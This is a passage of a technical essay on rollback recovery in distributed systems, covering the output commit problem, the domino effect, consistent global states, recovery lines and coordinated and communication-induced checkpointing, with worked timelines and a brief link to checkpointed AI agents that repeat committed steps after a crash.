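# The domino effect and the output commit problem: rollback recovery from distributed processes to AI agents

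## Processes, messages, checkpoints and the outside world

Rollback recovery lets long-running programs continue after a crash. As a program runs, it saves copies of its state, called checkpoints. After a crash, it returns to one of them, which is called a rollback, and repeats only the work it did since. Engineers have studied the method since at least the early 1970s, for uses including long scientific computations and telecommunication systems. It is fairly simple for a program that runs alone, but becomes harder when the program communicates.

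Suppose a program that pays a company's suppliers saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:04 it instructs the bank to pay a supplier 500 euros, and the bank does. At 10:05 the machine crashes, and the program restarts from the checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid. The bank's ledger still shows the payment. If the program carries on from there, it may well pay the supplier again. Or a credit note may arrive earlier in the rerun than it did the first time, so that the program decides not to pay, and the company's books then show no payment where the bank's ledger shows one. The output commit problem is deciding when it is safe to release an output such as this payment instruction.

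Suppose the same program had also sent a message, at 10:03, to a second program that keeps the company's accounts. The second program did not crash, but its state now depends on a message that the restored first program has no record of sending. Unlike the bank, the second program can go back to a checkpoint of its own. But if it has sent messages since that checkpoint, their receivers may have to go back too. This can continue until every program is back at its starting state, which is called the domino effect.

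AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software tools, now face both problems. They exchange messages with each other, and according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), they are restored from checkpoints by frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which developers use for agents that make payments, send messages and write files. In an experiment from *Nexus* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for running agents, an agent's process died after an outside service had committed the third of six steps but before the process could record the commit. An agent that restarted without a journal repeated the earlier steps.

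### The system model

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) sets out the small model used in the classical work. A system consists of a fixed number of processes, each a running program with its own state. Processes affect one another only by sending messages, so a full record of the messages, including their senders and recipients, is also a full record of the dependencies between processes.

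Rollback-recovery protocols generally assume that the network never splits into parts that cannot reach each other. Some also assume that all messages arrive in the order they were sent, while others allow the network to lose, duplicate or reorder messages.

In the fail-stop model, a process that fails stops and loses everything in its working memory. The model excludes processes that keep running and send wrong messages, as does the survey by Elnozahy and colleagues. A recovery protocol can therefore treat everything a process did before it crashed as correct, and only has to restore what the crash destroyed. Designers also choose how many failed processes a protocol should tolerate, from one to all of them, and some protocols cannot handle another failure during recovery.

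Only the data that processes put in stable storage survives a failure. Elnozahy and colleagues describe stable storage as an abstraction, meaning any storage that outlasts every failure the system is meant to tolerate. It does not have to be a disk, though people often assume it is one. If the system only has to survive one failure at a time, the memory of another process is enough. If machines may crash and restart, each can use its own disk. If a machine may be lost permanently, the data must be stored outside it, for example in a file system that keeps copies on several machines.

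A checkpoint is a copy of one process's state in stable storage. Each process saves one when it starts, so it always has a state to return to, and saves more as it runs.

The survey covers techniques in which the system takes checkpoints and recovers without the programmer's help. These techniques work even for programs written without crashes in mind. Without that help, however, the recovery system has no information about what any message means. It cannot distinguish a status report that nobody reads from an order to ship goods, so it has to treat every message as one that might matter.

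### Consistent global states

To restart the whole system, recovery has to choose a state for each process, and some combinations of states make no sense. Chandy and Lamport made this point precise in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), where they compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, the photographers cannot all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, yet the pictures must combine into a meaningful whole. Recording the states of processes is difficult in the same way because the processes share no clock.

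A set of process states is meaningful if every message that appears as received also appears as sent. Such a set is called a consistent global state. A single message m from process P to process Q is enough to show all the possible cases.

| P's state | Q's state | Possible without a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| has not sent m | has not received m | Yes, m is still to come |
| has sent m | has received m | Yes, m has arrived |
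| has sent m | has not received m | Yes, m is on its way |
| has not sent m | has received m | No |

The impossible case occurs when P sends m, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint taken before the send, while Q carries on with m in its state. After the restart, other messages may reach P in a different order, and P may send something else or nothing at all instead of m. Q would then have acted on a message that, in the restored system, P never sent. The solution is to roll Q back to a state before it received m.

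Chandy and Lamport reached the same rule by counting. In their example, processes p and q pass a single token back and forth over channels that deliver in order. Suppose an observer records p's state while p holds the token, then records the channel to q after p has sent the token into it. The combined record shows two tokens, though the system has only one. If the observer instead records the channel while it is empty, then records p after the token has left, the record shows no token.

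For the general rule, let s be the number of messages that p has sent along the channel at the moment of recording p, and s′ the number at the moment of recording the channel. Let r and r′ be the numbers that q has received from the channel at the recording of q and at the recording of the channel. Two tokens appeared because s was 0 and s′ was 1; the token vanished because s was 1 and s′ was 0. So a consistent record needs s = s′, and by the same reasoning r = r′. At any single moment a channel cannot have delivered more than went into it, so s′ ≥ r′. Together these give

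s ≥ r

which is the table's rule for any number of messages. The bottom row of the table is s = 0, r = 1. The counting also settles what belongs in the channel: exactly the messages from number r + 1 up to number s.

Recovery may restore a state that the system never passed through. For example, it may combine P's state from 10:00 with Q's state from 10:02, even if the two never existed at the same time. If no message contradicts this combination, a run in which P was slower would have produced it, and no process could distinguish the two runs. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore require only a state that could have occurred in a correct run without failures and that is consistent with what the system has already exchanged with the outside world.

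### Messages in transit

An in-transit message has been sent but not yet received. It does not violate consistency, but it can still be lost, and whether the loss matters depends on what the designer assumed about the network.

If the network may lose messages anyway, recovery can ignore those lost when a receiver crashes. Such a message looks just like one that the network dropped, which the programs must already handle.

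If the programs expect reliable delivery, recovery must also ensure that failures don't lose messages. Ordinary network software waits a while for a dead receiver, then reports to the sender that delivery failed. With rollback recovery that report would be misleading, because the receiver is coming back. The recovery system has to suppress the report and deliver the message once the receiver is running again. A message can also be lost after delivery. If Q receives m and then rolls back to a checkpoint from before the receipt, m is in transit in the restored state, but the network has already delivered it and holds no copy. Unless some process saved a copy, P's state shows m as sent and Q waits for it forever.

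### Happened before

Dependencies pass through chains of messages as well as single ones. The field describes them with the happened-before relation from *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978). Event a happened before event b if both are in the same process and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, whatever the clocks on the two machines show.

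Lamport explains that a happened before b when it is possible for a to affect b causally. Even if Q discarded m unread, the sending of m happened before everything Q does after receiving it. A recovery system that cannot interpret messages has to rely on this relation, so it will sometimes undo work that the lost message did not affect.

A set of process states is consistent exactly when, for every event it includes, it also includes every event that happened before that one. Within one process this holds automatically, since a state includes its own past. Between processes, it means that a set that includes the receipt of a message must also include its sending. Applying these two conditions repeatedly covers all earlier events, so one rollback can affect a chain of processes. If P's rollback erases the sending of m, it puts in doubt what Q did after receiving m. If Q then sent a message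 to a third process R, it also puts in doubt what R did after receiving that message, even if P and R never communicated directly.

Lamport left failures out of that paper, except to remark that failure is meaningful only in the context of physical time. A silent process may be dead or slow, and the order of events alone is not enough to tell which. In practice, someone has to choose a timeout and decide whether the process has failed. The fail-stop model assumes that this decision has already been made correctly.

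### The outside world

Everything so far relies on the receiver of a vanished message being able to roll back, but some receivers cannot. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover notes that a customer has taken. They model everything of this kind as one additional process, the outside-world process, which exchanges messages with the others but cannot fail or roll back. It also cannot keep state for the system or take part in recovery, so the system cannot rely on it to report what it received or to resend a message.

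The model assumes that the outside world never fails. Printers do fail, but the recovery system has no checkpoint of a printer or a customer, so it could not restore one. Because the model treats the outside world as a process, the same definition of consistency applies to it. If the outside world has received an output, the system's state must show that output as sent. When Q holds a message that P's state does not show as sent, recovery can either roll Q back or bring P forward to a state in which it sent the message. For the outside world, which cannot be rolled back, only the second option is left. Once the supplier has the 500 euros, the only acceptable states of the payment program are those in which it paid.

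Inputs raise the opposite problem, because a rollback can lose them. If a cash machine's program receives the amount a customer typed and then rolls back to an earlier checkpoint, the amount is in transit again, and the customer will not retype it. The common approach is to write each input to stable storage before the program processes it. The survey measures the overhead of handling inputs and outputs by how long an input waits to be used or an output waits to be released, and by how much the whole system slows down.

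The boundary of the outside world is partly a matter of choice. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent by the IBM researchers Strom and Yemini, treats printers and other devices as external but notes that they differ widely in intelligence. For a simple device that nobody can reprogram, even the acknowledgement "input received" counts as an output, because the device may then delete its copy of the input, and if the system loses the input too, no copy remains. A more capable device can keep its own log of what it sent, so the system doesn't need to save the input. Assuming that the outside world has no memory is therefore the most cautious choice, but it is often more cautious than necessary, since some external systems, such as a bank's, keep excellent records.

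Strom and Yemini also supplied the field's standard for a correct recovery. In their 1985 formulation, which Elnozahy and colleagues quote, a system recovers correctly if its internal state is consistent with its observable behaviour before the failure. The system need not return to its state just before the crash. The payment program may lose everything it did between 10:00 and 10:05 that no outsider saw, as long as the invoice ends up marked as paid.

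By this standard, the domino effect alone does not make recovery incorrect. A system that has sent no output to the outside world can roll back to its starting state and still recover correctly, though it loses all its work. Once it has sent an output, rolling back that far is correct only if re-execution is certain to reach a state consistent with that output.

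## 1975 to 1980: the domino effect

The domino effect was discovered through research on programming mistakes rather than crashes. In the 1970s, Brian Randell and his colleagues at Newcastle University wanted programs to survive their own design errors. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Randell (1978) describes the aim as coping with remaining design errors, particularly in system software, as well as occasional hardware faults.

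The group's main tool was the recovery block, which grew out of *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974). The programmer writes several versions of the same code, along with an acceptance test for their results. For a sorting routine, the test might check that the output is in order and has as many items as the input. The process saves its state, runs one version and applies the test. If the result fails, the process returns to the saved state and tries another version, until one passes or none are left.

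This works well for a process on its own. But a process that exchanges messages may pass a bad result to a neighbour before failing its test, and then the rollback spreads. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) trace the domino effect to interacting processes that each planned their recovery separately, so a single error could leave all of them unable to recover.

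Design errors make the problem worse than crashes do, in two ways. First, under the fail-stop model a crashed process's checkpoint is reliable, but a checkpoint from a process with a design error may not be. If a bad message from a neighbour arrived before the save, the saved state may already contain the error, and restarting from it may reproduce the failure. Second, a receiver that goes back needs its old messages again, so unless copies exist, the senders have to go back as well. Shin and Lee (1984), in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes*, therefore allow no message in either direction to fall between the saves that the processes restart from.

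### Conversations

To prevent the domino effect, Randell proposed a structure he called a conversation. Processes that need to exchange messages enter a conversation together, and each saves its state on entering. While inside, they communicate only with one another. Each has its own acceptance test, and none may leave until all have passed their tests. If one fails, they all return to the states they saved on entry and try again with other versions of their code. Rollback can't spread past the entry states, because no process outside has received anything from the group.

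The price is waiting. Shin and Lee estimated it for processes that synchronise their saves, of which they treat conversations as a special case. Suppose n processes each need a random time to reach their test, with process i needing 1/μᵢ on average, and let Z be the time the slowest one takes. Every process waits for the slowest, so the average loss of computing time is

n · E(Z) − (1/μ₁ + … + 1/μₙ)

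Shin and Lee assume exponentially distributed times. Three similar processes that average one time unit each then have E(Z) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and lose 2.5 units of computing time at each synchronisation for every 3 units of work. Ten such processes lose about 19 units for every 10 units of work.

Conversations also require the programmer to know which processes will interact and when. A system that saves checkpoints without the programmer's help lacks this information, and its simplest option is to have each process save checkpoints on its own.

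### One crash, seven rollbacks

In uncoordinated checkpointing, each process saves its state independently of the others. Elnozahy and colleagues consider this autonomy the method's main advantage, because a process can save when it has little state to store. For example, a program that builds a large temporary table and reduces it to one total benefits from saving just after it discards the table. Processes also don't have to wait for each other to save during normal execution.

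Suppose two processes, P and Q, exchange messages that each take one time unit to arrive. P saves its state at times 0, 20 and 40, and Q at 0, 10, 30 and 50. P sends messages to Q at 5, 25 and 45, and Q sends messages to P at 15, 35 and 52. Q crashes at 55. Suppose also that the system keeps copies of messages, which is the milder case because undoing a send forces the receiver to roll back, but undoing a receipt does not force the sender to.

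Q returns to its latest checkpoint, at 50. That erases its send at 52, but P received the message at 53, so P's state now depends on a message that Q has no record of sending. P has to go back to 40. This erases P's send at 45, which Q received at 46. Q's checkpoint at 50 includes that receipt, so Q has to go back again.

| Rollback | Newly erased send | Where the receipt survives |
|---|---|---|
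| Q returns to 50 | Q's send at 52 | P's current state (received at 53) |
| P returns to 40 | P's send at 45 | Q's checkpoint at 50 (received at 46) |
| Q returns to 30 | Q's send at 35 | P's checkpoint at 40 (received at 36) |
| P returns to 20 | P's send at 25 | Q's checkpoint at 30 (received at 26) |
| Q returns to 10 | Q's send at 15 | P's checkpoint at 20 (received at 16) |
| P returns to 0 | P's send at 5 | Q's checkpoint at 10 (received at 6) |
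| Q returns to 0 | none | nowhere |

Both processes are back at the start, and each has lost 55 units of work. If Q had been running alone, it would have lost 5.

Small changes to the timeline would have greatly reduced the rollback. If Q had crashed at 51, before its last send, it would have gone back to 50 and P would not have had to roll back. If P had saved once more, at 50, the crash at 55 would have set each process back 5 units, because P's extra checkpoint would have included the send at 45 but not the receipt at 53.

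### Finding the recovery line

The recovery line is the most recent set of checkpoints, one per process, that forms a consistent global state. A process that did not crash may be able to use its current state instead of a checkpoint. In the table, the line was found by trial and error. Bhargava and Lian showed in 1988 how to find it in one pass with a rollback-dependency graph, which Elnozahy and colleagues describe.

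While the system runs, each process has to number its checkpoint intervals, the stretches between one checkpoint and the next. It attaches its name and current interval number to every message it sends. The receiver records which of its own intervals the message arrived in and saves this record to stable storage with its next checkpoint.

The graph has a node for each checkpoint and one for each process's state at the time of the failure. An edge runs from each node to the next node of the same process. Each message also adds an edge, from the node that ends the interval in which the message was sent to the node that ends the interval in which it arrived. An edge from A to B means that if the interval ending at A has to be undone, the interval ending at B has to be undone too.

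In the example, let P20 stand for P's checkpoint at 20, and let P55 and Q55 stand for the states at the time of the crash. The six messages give these edges:

| Message | Sent during | Received during | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q, sent at 5 | P, 0 to 20 | Q, 0 to 10 | P20 → Q10 |
| Q to P, sent at 15 | Q, 10 to 30 | P, 0 to 20 | Q30 → P20 |
| P to Q, sent at 25 | P, 20 to 40 | Q, 10 to 30 | P40 → Q30 |
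| Q to P, sent at 35 | Q, 30 to 50 | P, 20 to 40 | Q50 → P40 |
| P to Q, sent at 45 | P, 40 to 55 | Q, 30 to 50 | P55 → Q50 |
| Q to P, sent at 52 | Q, 50 to 55 | P, 40 to 55 | Q55 → P55 |

One finds the recovery line by marking the node for the crashed process's lost state and every node reachable from it. From Q55, the edges lead to P55, then Q50, P40, Q30, P20 and Q10. The recovery line consists of the last unmarked node of each process. Only P0 and Q0 remain unmarked, so both processes restart from 0.

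If Q had crashed at 51, the last message would not exist, so no edge would leave Q's final node. The marking would stop immediately, and the recovery line would consist of Q50 and P's current state.

The restarting process asks all the others for their notes. They stop work and reply, and the restarting process calculates the recovery line and announces it. Each process then goes directly to its place on the line, so Q rolls back once instead of four times. Because receivers keep the notes, a crash destroys only those about messages that arrived after the last save. Losing them does no harm, since the crash also wiped out the interval in which those messages arrived.

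In 1993, Wang proposed a variant called the checkpoint graph. Each message's edge in this graph starts at the sender's last checkpoint before the message was sent. The message sent at 45 then gives an edge from P40 to Q50, two checkpoints that cannot be part of the same consistent state. Both graphs always give the same recovery line.

### Checkpoints that never help

In the example, P and Q saved five checkpoints after their initial ones, but by the time Q crashed, none of the five could be used for recovery. P's checkpoint at 20, for example, includes the message that Q sent at 15, so it needs a Q checkpoint from after 15. The earliest is the one at 30, but that checkpoint and every later Q checkpoint include the message that P sent at 25, after P's checkpoint. The same argument rules out the other four. Elnozahy and colleagues describe such checkpoints as useless, since the processes incur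 the full overhead of saving them without moving the recovery line forward.

A process also can't keep only its latest checkpoint, because a neighbour's crash may roll it back unpredictably far. N processes never need to store more than N(N + 1)/2 checkpoints in total. That limit is 3 for two processes and 5,050 for a hundred, which in the larger system averages about fifty per process.

Staying under this limit requires periodically deleting old checkpoints, which adds overhead. The usual procedure finds the most advanced recovery line and deletes every checkpoint before it. In the example, this would delete nothing because the recovery line never moves past 0. Removing the five checkpoints would require another algorithm by Wang, which identifies useless checkpoints. Sending output to the outside world also adds overhead, because the processes must first work out the recovery line together,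 which takes away much of their autonomy.

### How far rollback spreads

The timeline of P and Q is an artificial worst case, with saves and messages interlocked so that no recovery line can form. Shin and Lee asked how often recovery lines appear without this arrangement, using a model in which processes save and pairs of processes exchange messages at random moments. They studied the time between one recovery line and the next because it is an upper limit on how far a failure can roll the system back.

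They simulated three processes with several combinations of saving and messaging rates. When each process saved once per time unit on average, and each pair exchanged one message per unit, a new recovery line appeared every 2.6 units. When one process saved three times as often as another, with the total number of saves unchanged, the gap grew to between 3.2 and 3.4 units. Changing which pairs exchanged the most messages had little effect. The three processes saved 7.4 to 9.9 states in all between one recovery line and the next, although a line uses only one state from each process.

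The average combines short and long waits. If the next event after a recovery line is another save, a new line forms at once. In the balanced case this happens half the time. If a message comes first, the model's equations give a wait of almost five units. A failure in this system will therefore usually undo either very little work or several checkpoints' worth.

The average time between recovery lines grows quickly with the number of processes, as Shin and Lee's plots also show. If every pair still exchanges one message per time unit, the same equations give 1 time unit for two processes, 2.5 for three, 10.5 for four and 63 for five.

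These numbers are too pessimistic, probably by a lot for the larger groups. The model counts a recovery line only if, at some moment, the latest action of every process was a save. If A and B both save, then exchange a message, and then C saves without having communicated with anyone, the three checkpoints form a valid recovery line. The model doesn't count it because A and B have been active since they saved. The model also uses the strict rule for recovery blocks, under which a message in either direction breaks a line. A system that keeps copies of its messages would do better.

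The assumption of random timing has the opposite effect. With random timing, a recovery line always appears eventually, so a return to the beginning becomes less likely the longer a program runs. But P and Q could repeat their pattern for a year and still fall back to 0. Programs that save and send at a fixed rhythm might fall into such a pattern, although a small shift in the rhythm would break it.

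The full domino effect therefore looks mainly like a worst case, as Shin and Lee also describe it. Their evidence comes from a model, not running systems, but it suggests that the more common risk is a partial rollback that discards several checkpoints, and that this risk rises steeply as more processes exchange more messages. They also point out that a designer cannot predict when processes will interact, so placing checkpoints carefully in advance is not enough to rule out the worst case.

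### Rules for when to save

If placing the saves in advance doesn't work, a process can decide when to save as it runs, based on the messages it sends and receives. D. L. Russell published such a rule in 1980. In *Recovery Blocks for Communicating Systems*, Velardi and Ciciani (1983) write it as a repeating pattern in which a process saves, receives any number of messages, then sends any number of messages. A process that has sent a message must save again before it receives one.

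The rule limits which sends a rollback can erase. Suppose A crashes and its rollback erases a message y that B has received. B returns to its last save before y arrived. Because the rule puts receipts before sends, B can only have received messages between that save and the arrival of y, so its rollback erases only sends it made after y arrived. If any of those force a third process C to roll back, C erases only sends that are later still. The chain of erased sends therefore moves forward in time and soon ends, whereas in the example it moved backward to 0. No process has to go back further than its last save before the point to which A returned.

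Russell had each process record the messages it receives, so that B can reread its earlier messages from that record.

In the example, P would have to save just before its receipts at 16, 36 and 53, and Q just before its receipts at 26 and 46. That makes five saves after the initial ones, the same number as before. When Q crashes at 55, it returns to its save just before 46, which undoes its send at 52. P returns to its save just before 53, and the rollback stops there because P has sent nothing since. Q loses 9 units and P loses 2, compared with 55 each under the original timetable.

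Another approach, saving a process's state immediately before every send, prevents rollback from spreading. The usual reference for it is Joel Bartlett's 1981 paper on the operating system of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers. A process that crashes after a send returns to the state it saved just before that send. Nothing unpredictable can happen between the save and the send, so the process sends the same message again, and the receiver only has to recognise the duplicate and discard it. In the example, Q would return to 52 and lose 3 units, and P would lose nothing.

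This requires one save for every message sent, and Velardi and Ciciani worried about the overhead. In their own scheme, a system procedure tests each message before it is sent and saves the sender's state afterward. If the tests are reliable, no error reaches another process and the sender can delete its previous checkpoint immediately. But they concede that the overhead can become unacceptable when a process sends many messages in a row, so for such runs they test and save only after the last message. Rollback can then spread again, but as long as the process receives nothing during the run, it meets Russell's condition and there is no domino effect.

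They also give a simple way to delete old checkpoints under these conditions. In the worst case, the process whose latest checkpoint is the oldest fails, and every other process has to return to its last checkpoint taken at or before that one. Each process can delete anything older than the checkpoint it would return to, and no dependency graph is needed.

The processes lose the freedom to choose when to save, which was the attraction of uncoordinated checkpointing. The number of saves now depends on the message traffic. Under Russell's rule, a process that alternates between sending and receiving a thousand times a second has to save a thousand times a second, and it would save just as often if it saved before every send.

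## 1984 to 1999: coordinated and communication-induced checkpointing

Processes regain control of how many checkpoints they take by agreeing on when to take them. In coordinated checkpointing, all processes save as part of one operation that ensures their saved states form a consistent global state. After a crash, every process returns to its latest checkpoint, so there is no need to search for a recovery line, and rollback cannot spread to earlier checkpoints.

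Tamir and Séquin (1984), in *Error Recovery in Multicomputers Using Global Checkpoints*, proposed such a scheme for computers built from many processors that communicate by messages. They intended it for non-interactive applications. In the straightforward version that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, communication stops while one process acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator saves a checkpoint and asks every other process to do the same.
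2. Each of the others stops work, waits for the messages already on their way to arrive, saves a tentative checkpoint and sends an acknowledgement.
3. Once the coordinator has every acknowledgement, it sends out a commit message.
4. On receiving the commit message, each process replaces its old permanent checkpoint with the tentative one in a single indivisible step, then resumes work.

Suppose Q coordinates a checkpoint at time 50 in the timeline of P and Q. The request reaches P at 51, the acknowledgement reaches Q at 52, and the commit message reaches P at 53. P has to pause for two time units, even if saving takes no time. When Q crashes at 55, Q rolls back to 50 and P to 51, so they keep all work done before 50. With uncoordinated checkpoints, both processes rolled back to 0.

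The tentative stage protects against a crash during checkpointing. Suppose P and Q hold a coordinated checkpoint from time 40 and, without a tentative stage, Q overwrites its copy with its state at 50 before P has saved. If P then crashes, it has only its state from 40, which does not include the message it sent at 45. Q's new checkpoint includes the receipt of that message, and Q no longer has the old checkpoint that matched P's.

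### Markers

Stopping every process slows the computation and serves only to prevent one mistake. If P saves and then sends a message that reaches Q before Q saves, Q's checkpoint will record receiving a message that P's checkpoint does not record sending. Chandy and Lamport found a way to prevent this while the processes keep working. They designed it to detect conditions that stay true once they arise, such as a deadlock, and mentioned checkpointing as a further use. According to Lamport, Chandy posed the problem over dinner, and by the next morning each had found the same solution.

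The solution uses an extra message called a marker, which doesn't affect the program's own work. A process that records its state must send a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there. If a process receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it records its state at once and records the channel that delivered the marker as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records that channel as containing every message that arrived on it after the recording and before the marker.

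Suppose P starts a snapshot at 52, just as Q sends its last message.

| Time | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | records its state, sends a marker | sends its message to P |
| 53 | receives Q's message and adds a copy to the channel record | receives the marker, records its state and an empty channel from P, sends a marker back |
| 54 | receives Q's marker and closes the channel record, which holds one message | continues work |

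If these records have reached stable storage by the time Q crashes at 55, Q restarts from 53 and P from 52. In these restored states, Q has sent a message that P has not received, so P reads it from the channel record. Programs that tolerate lost messages don't need that record.

The algorithm depends on channels that deliver every message in order. A lost marker would leave the snapshot unfinished, and a message that overtook a marker could reach Q before Q saved, which markers are meant to prevent. In 1987, Lai and Yang removed the need for ordered delivery by attaching the marker to every message sent after the save, so that the receiver saves before processing such a message even if it arrives out of order.

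Like a restored state, a snapshot may show a state that the system never passed through. In Chandy and Lamport's example, process p records its state, sends a marker and then sends a message M to q. Process q then sends a message M′ to p before receiving the marker. The snapshot therefore shows M′ as sent and M as unsent, although p actually sent M before q sent M′.

Their proof that this does no harm reorders events. An event is early if it came before its own process recorded its state, and late otherwise. If a late event comes directly before an early one, the two must belong to different processes. The late event also cannot be the sending of a message that the early event receives, because a marker travelled ahead of that message and would have made the receiver record its state first. Neither event affects the other, so swapping them gives another possible run. After enough swaps, all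 the early events come first, and the system at that point is in the recorded state. The system could therefore have passed through the recorded state between the state in which the snapshot began and the one in which it ended.

Each direction of each channel carries one marker, so a hundred processes that can all reach each other exchange 9,900 markers. Processes whose clocks agree to within a known margin can coordinate without these messages. Every process saves its state at a set time, then waits for the largest possible clock difference plus the longest time it can take to detect a failure. By then, every other process has either saved its state or been detected as failed.

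### Involving fewer processes

Both methods make every process save, even one that has been working alone. Koo and Toueg removed this requirement in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems*, first presented in 1986. In Elnozahy and colleagues' summary, only processes that have communicated with the initiator since the last checkpoint, directly or through others, need to save. Koo and Toueg's own rule is narrower because it depends on who sent the messages. If process Q asks process P to save, P needs to do so only if Q's new checkpoint records receiving a message from P that P's last permanent checkpoint does not record sending.

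Suppose processes P and Q both have a permanent checkpoint from time 50, and one of them starts another at time 54. Since time 50, Q has sent P a message and received none, so Q can take a checkpoint alone. If P starts the checkpoint, Q must take one too, because P has received Q's message.

P and Q can check this with numbered messages. Q's request includes the number of the last message it received from P since Q's previous checkpoint. P compares it with the number of the first message it sent to Q since P's last checkpoint, and saves if Q's number is the same or higher. P then sends similar requests to the processes from which it has received messages, and so on, until the requests reach no new processes. Replies travel back along the same routes, and the initiator decides whether all the tentative checkpoints become permanent or none do. Between saving and learning the decision, a process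 may receive messages but not send any. Koo and Toueg proved that the set of participants is minimal. If the initiator saves and any other participant keeps its old checkpoint, the result is inconsistent.

The saving can be large when processes work in small groups. It disappears when each process has recently received messages from all the others, as is common in scientific computing.

Koo and Toueg likewise limited rollback, so that a crash need not send every process back. They also noticed that without coordination, processes can keep rolling back forever. Suppose P crashes, returns to its checkpoint and resumes work while an old message from Q is still in transit. P's rollback has erased the sending of a message that Q received, so Q must roll back too. This erases the sending of the old message, which P has since received. P must then roll back again, erasing the sending of any messages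 since its restart, some of which Q may already have received. The two can keep forcing each other back without any further crash. Koo and Toueg prevent this by making rollback a two-stage operation too, in which the processes involved send nothing until they all know the decision.

In a two-stage decision, if the initiator crashes at the wrong moment, processes holding tentative checkpoints may have to wait until they learn what it decided. A three-stage version avoids the wait but requires more messages. If Q saves alone at 54 and then both Q and P crash, recovery pairs Q's state at 54 with P's at 50. The message sent at 52 is then in transit, and some other mechanism has to deliver it again.

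### Numbering the checkpoints

In communication-induced checkpointing, the ordinary messages a process receives help determine when it saves its state. Each process takes local checkpoints independently, but it must sometimes take a forced checkpoint before processing an incoming message.

Briatico, Ciuffoletti and Simoncini published an early communication-induced checkpointing protocol in 1984. *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues, 1999) describes it in three rules. Each process keeps an index that starts at 0 and increases by one at every local checkpoint. It attaches the current index to each message it sends. If a message arrives with a higher index than the receiver's own, the receiver raises its index to match and takes a checkpoint before processing the message.

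In the timeline, Q saves at 10, which raises its index to 1, and sends a message at 15. The message reaches P at 16 while P's index is still 0, so P has to save first. P's own save at 20 raises its index to 2, and the message it sends at 25 forces Q to save at 26. This continues to the end:

| Index | P's checkpoint | Q's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16, forced | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 26, forced |
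| 3 | 36, forced | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 46, forced |
| 5 | 53, forced | 50 |

Each row is a consistent global state. When Q crashes at 55, it restarts from 50, and P restarts from 53, just before P processed Q's last message. Q loses 5 units and P loses 2. This requires five forced checkpoints in addition to the five that the processes chose to make.

The rule works because any message P sends after its checkpoint k carries an index of at least k. If Q's index is below k, Q saves a checkpoint before it processes the message. If Q's index is already k or more, Q made checkpoint k earlier. Either way, Q's checkpoint k cannot include the message. When a process's index jumps past a number, its next checkpoint serves as the missing one.

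In this timeline, the index rule forces checkpoints at the same moments as Russell's rule, but only because the processes save so often. Russell's rule forces a checkpoint at every switch from sending to receiving. The index rule forces at most one per process between two saves, even over a thousand exchanges, because the indices agree after the first forced checkpoint. In effect, each local checkpoint starts a global one, and ordinary messages serve as markers. Designers of coordinated protocols borrowed the idea, using indices in place of markers.

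### Zigzag cycles

The five checkpoints that P and Q chose to save were useless in the uncoordinated timeline, but in the table each one can be combined with a checkpoint from the other process to form a consistent global state. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Consistent Global Snapshots* (1993; journal article 1995), Netzer and Xu found the exact condition that separates the two cases, which gave the first complete test for whether a given checkpoint could belong to such a state.

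Two checkpoints can be consistent with each other and still be unusable together. Suppose process A saves a checkpoint and then sends a message to C, while B saves one after receiving a message from C. A and B have never communicated, so their checkpoints are consistent. But if C sent its message to B before receiving A's, and did not save in between, C has no checkpoint that matches both. Such a checkpoint would have to include the sending and exclude the receipt.

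Netzer and Xu described such links as zigzag paths. A zigzag path from one checkpoint to another is a chain of messages in which the first leaves after the starting checkpoint, the last arrives before the final checkpoint, and the receiver of each message sends the next one in the same checkpoint interval or a later one. Unlike in a happened-before chain, the receiver may send the next message before it receives the previous one, as C did. Order within an interval doesn't matter for recovery, because a process can restore only the states it saved at the interval's ends.

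They proved that a checkpoint is useless exactly when a zigzag path, called a zigzag cycle, leads from it back to itself. Q's checkpoint at 10 is useless for this reason. Q sends a message at 15, after the checkpoint, and P receives it at 16. P sent a message at 5, in the same interval between 0 and 20, and Q received it at 6, before the checkpoint. The messages sent at 15 and 5, in that order, form the cycle.

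This agrees with the uncoordinated timeline, where Q's checkpoint at 10 is not consistent with any of P's. Under the index rule, P takes a forced checkpoint at 16, between the two messages, which breaks the cycle and makes Q's checkpoint usable.

The theorem meant that protocol designers could let processes save checkpoints freely and force one only where a cycle might otherwise form. But a process has only its own messages and whatever information other processes attach to them, and it must decide whether to force a checkpoint before it knows what they will do next. Tsai, Wang and Kuo (1999) showed in *Evaluations of domino-free communication-induced checkpointing protocols* that no protocol that decides as the program runs can be optimal in the number of checkpoints it forces.

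### Counting the forced checkpoints

For fifteen years, researchers developed communication-induced checkpointing protocols mostly in theory. The protocols were attractive mainly because a process could save its state when that state was small, and because no process had to join a global operation, so the method should suit large systems. Alvisi and colleagues tested both claims by running four fluid-dynamics benchmark programs on four networked workstations. They chose the programs to represent the long computations that usually rely on checkpointing. The processes made local checkpoints at random moments, on average every 360 or every 480 seconds.

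The study compared the index rule with two other protocols. One, by Hélary and colleagues, attaches more information to each message so that the receiver can skip some unnecessary saves. The other, by Baldoni and colleagues, saves as soon as it finds a pattern of messages that might become a zigzag cycle. The table gives the average number of checkpoints per process at the 360-second setting and the increase over the benchmark's normal running time.

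| Program | Local | Forced, index rule | Forced, pattern rule | Extra time, index rule | Extra time, pattern rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 6 | 15 | 63 | 40% | 54% |
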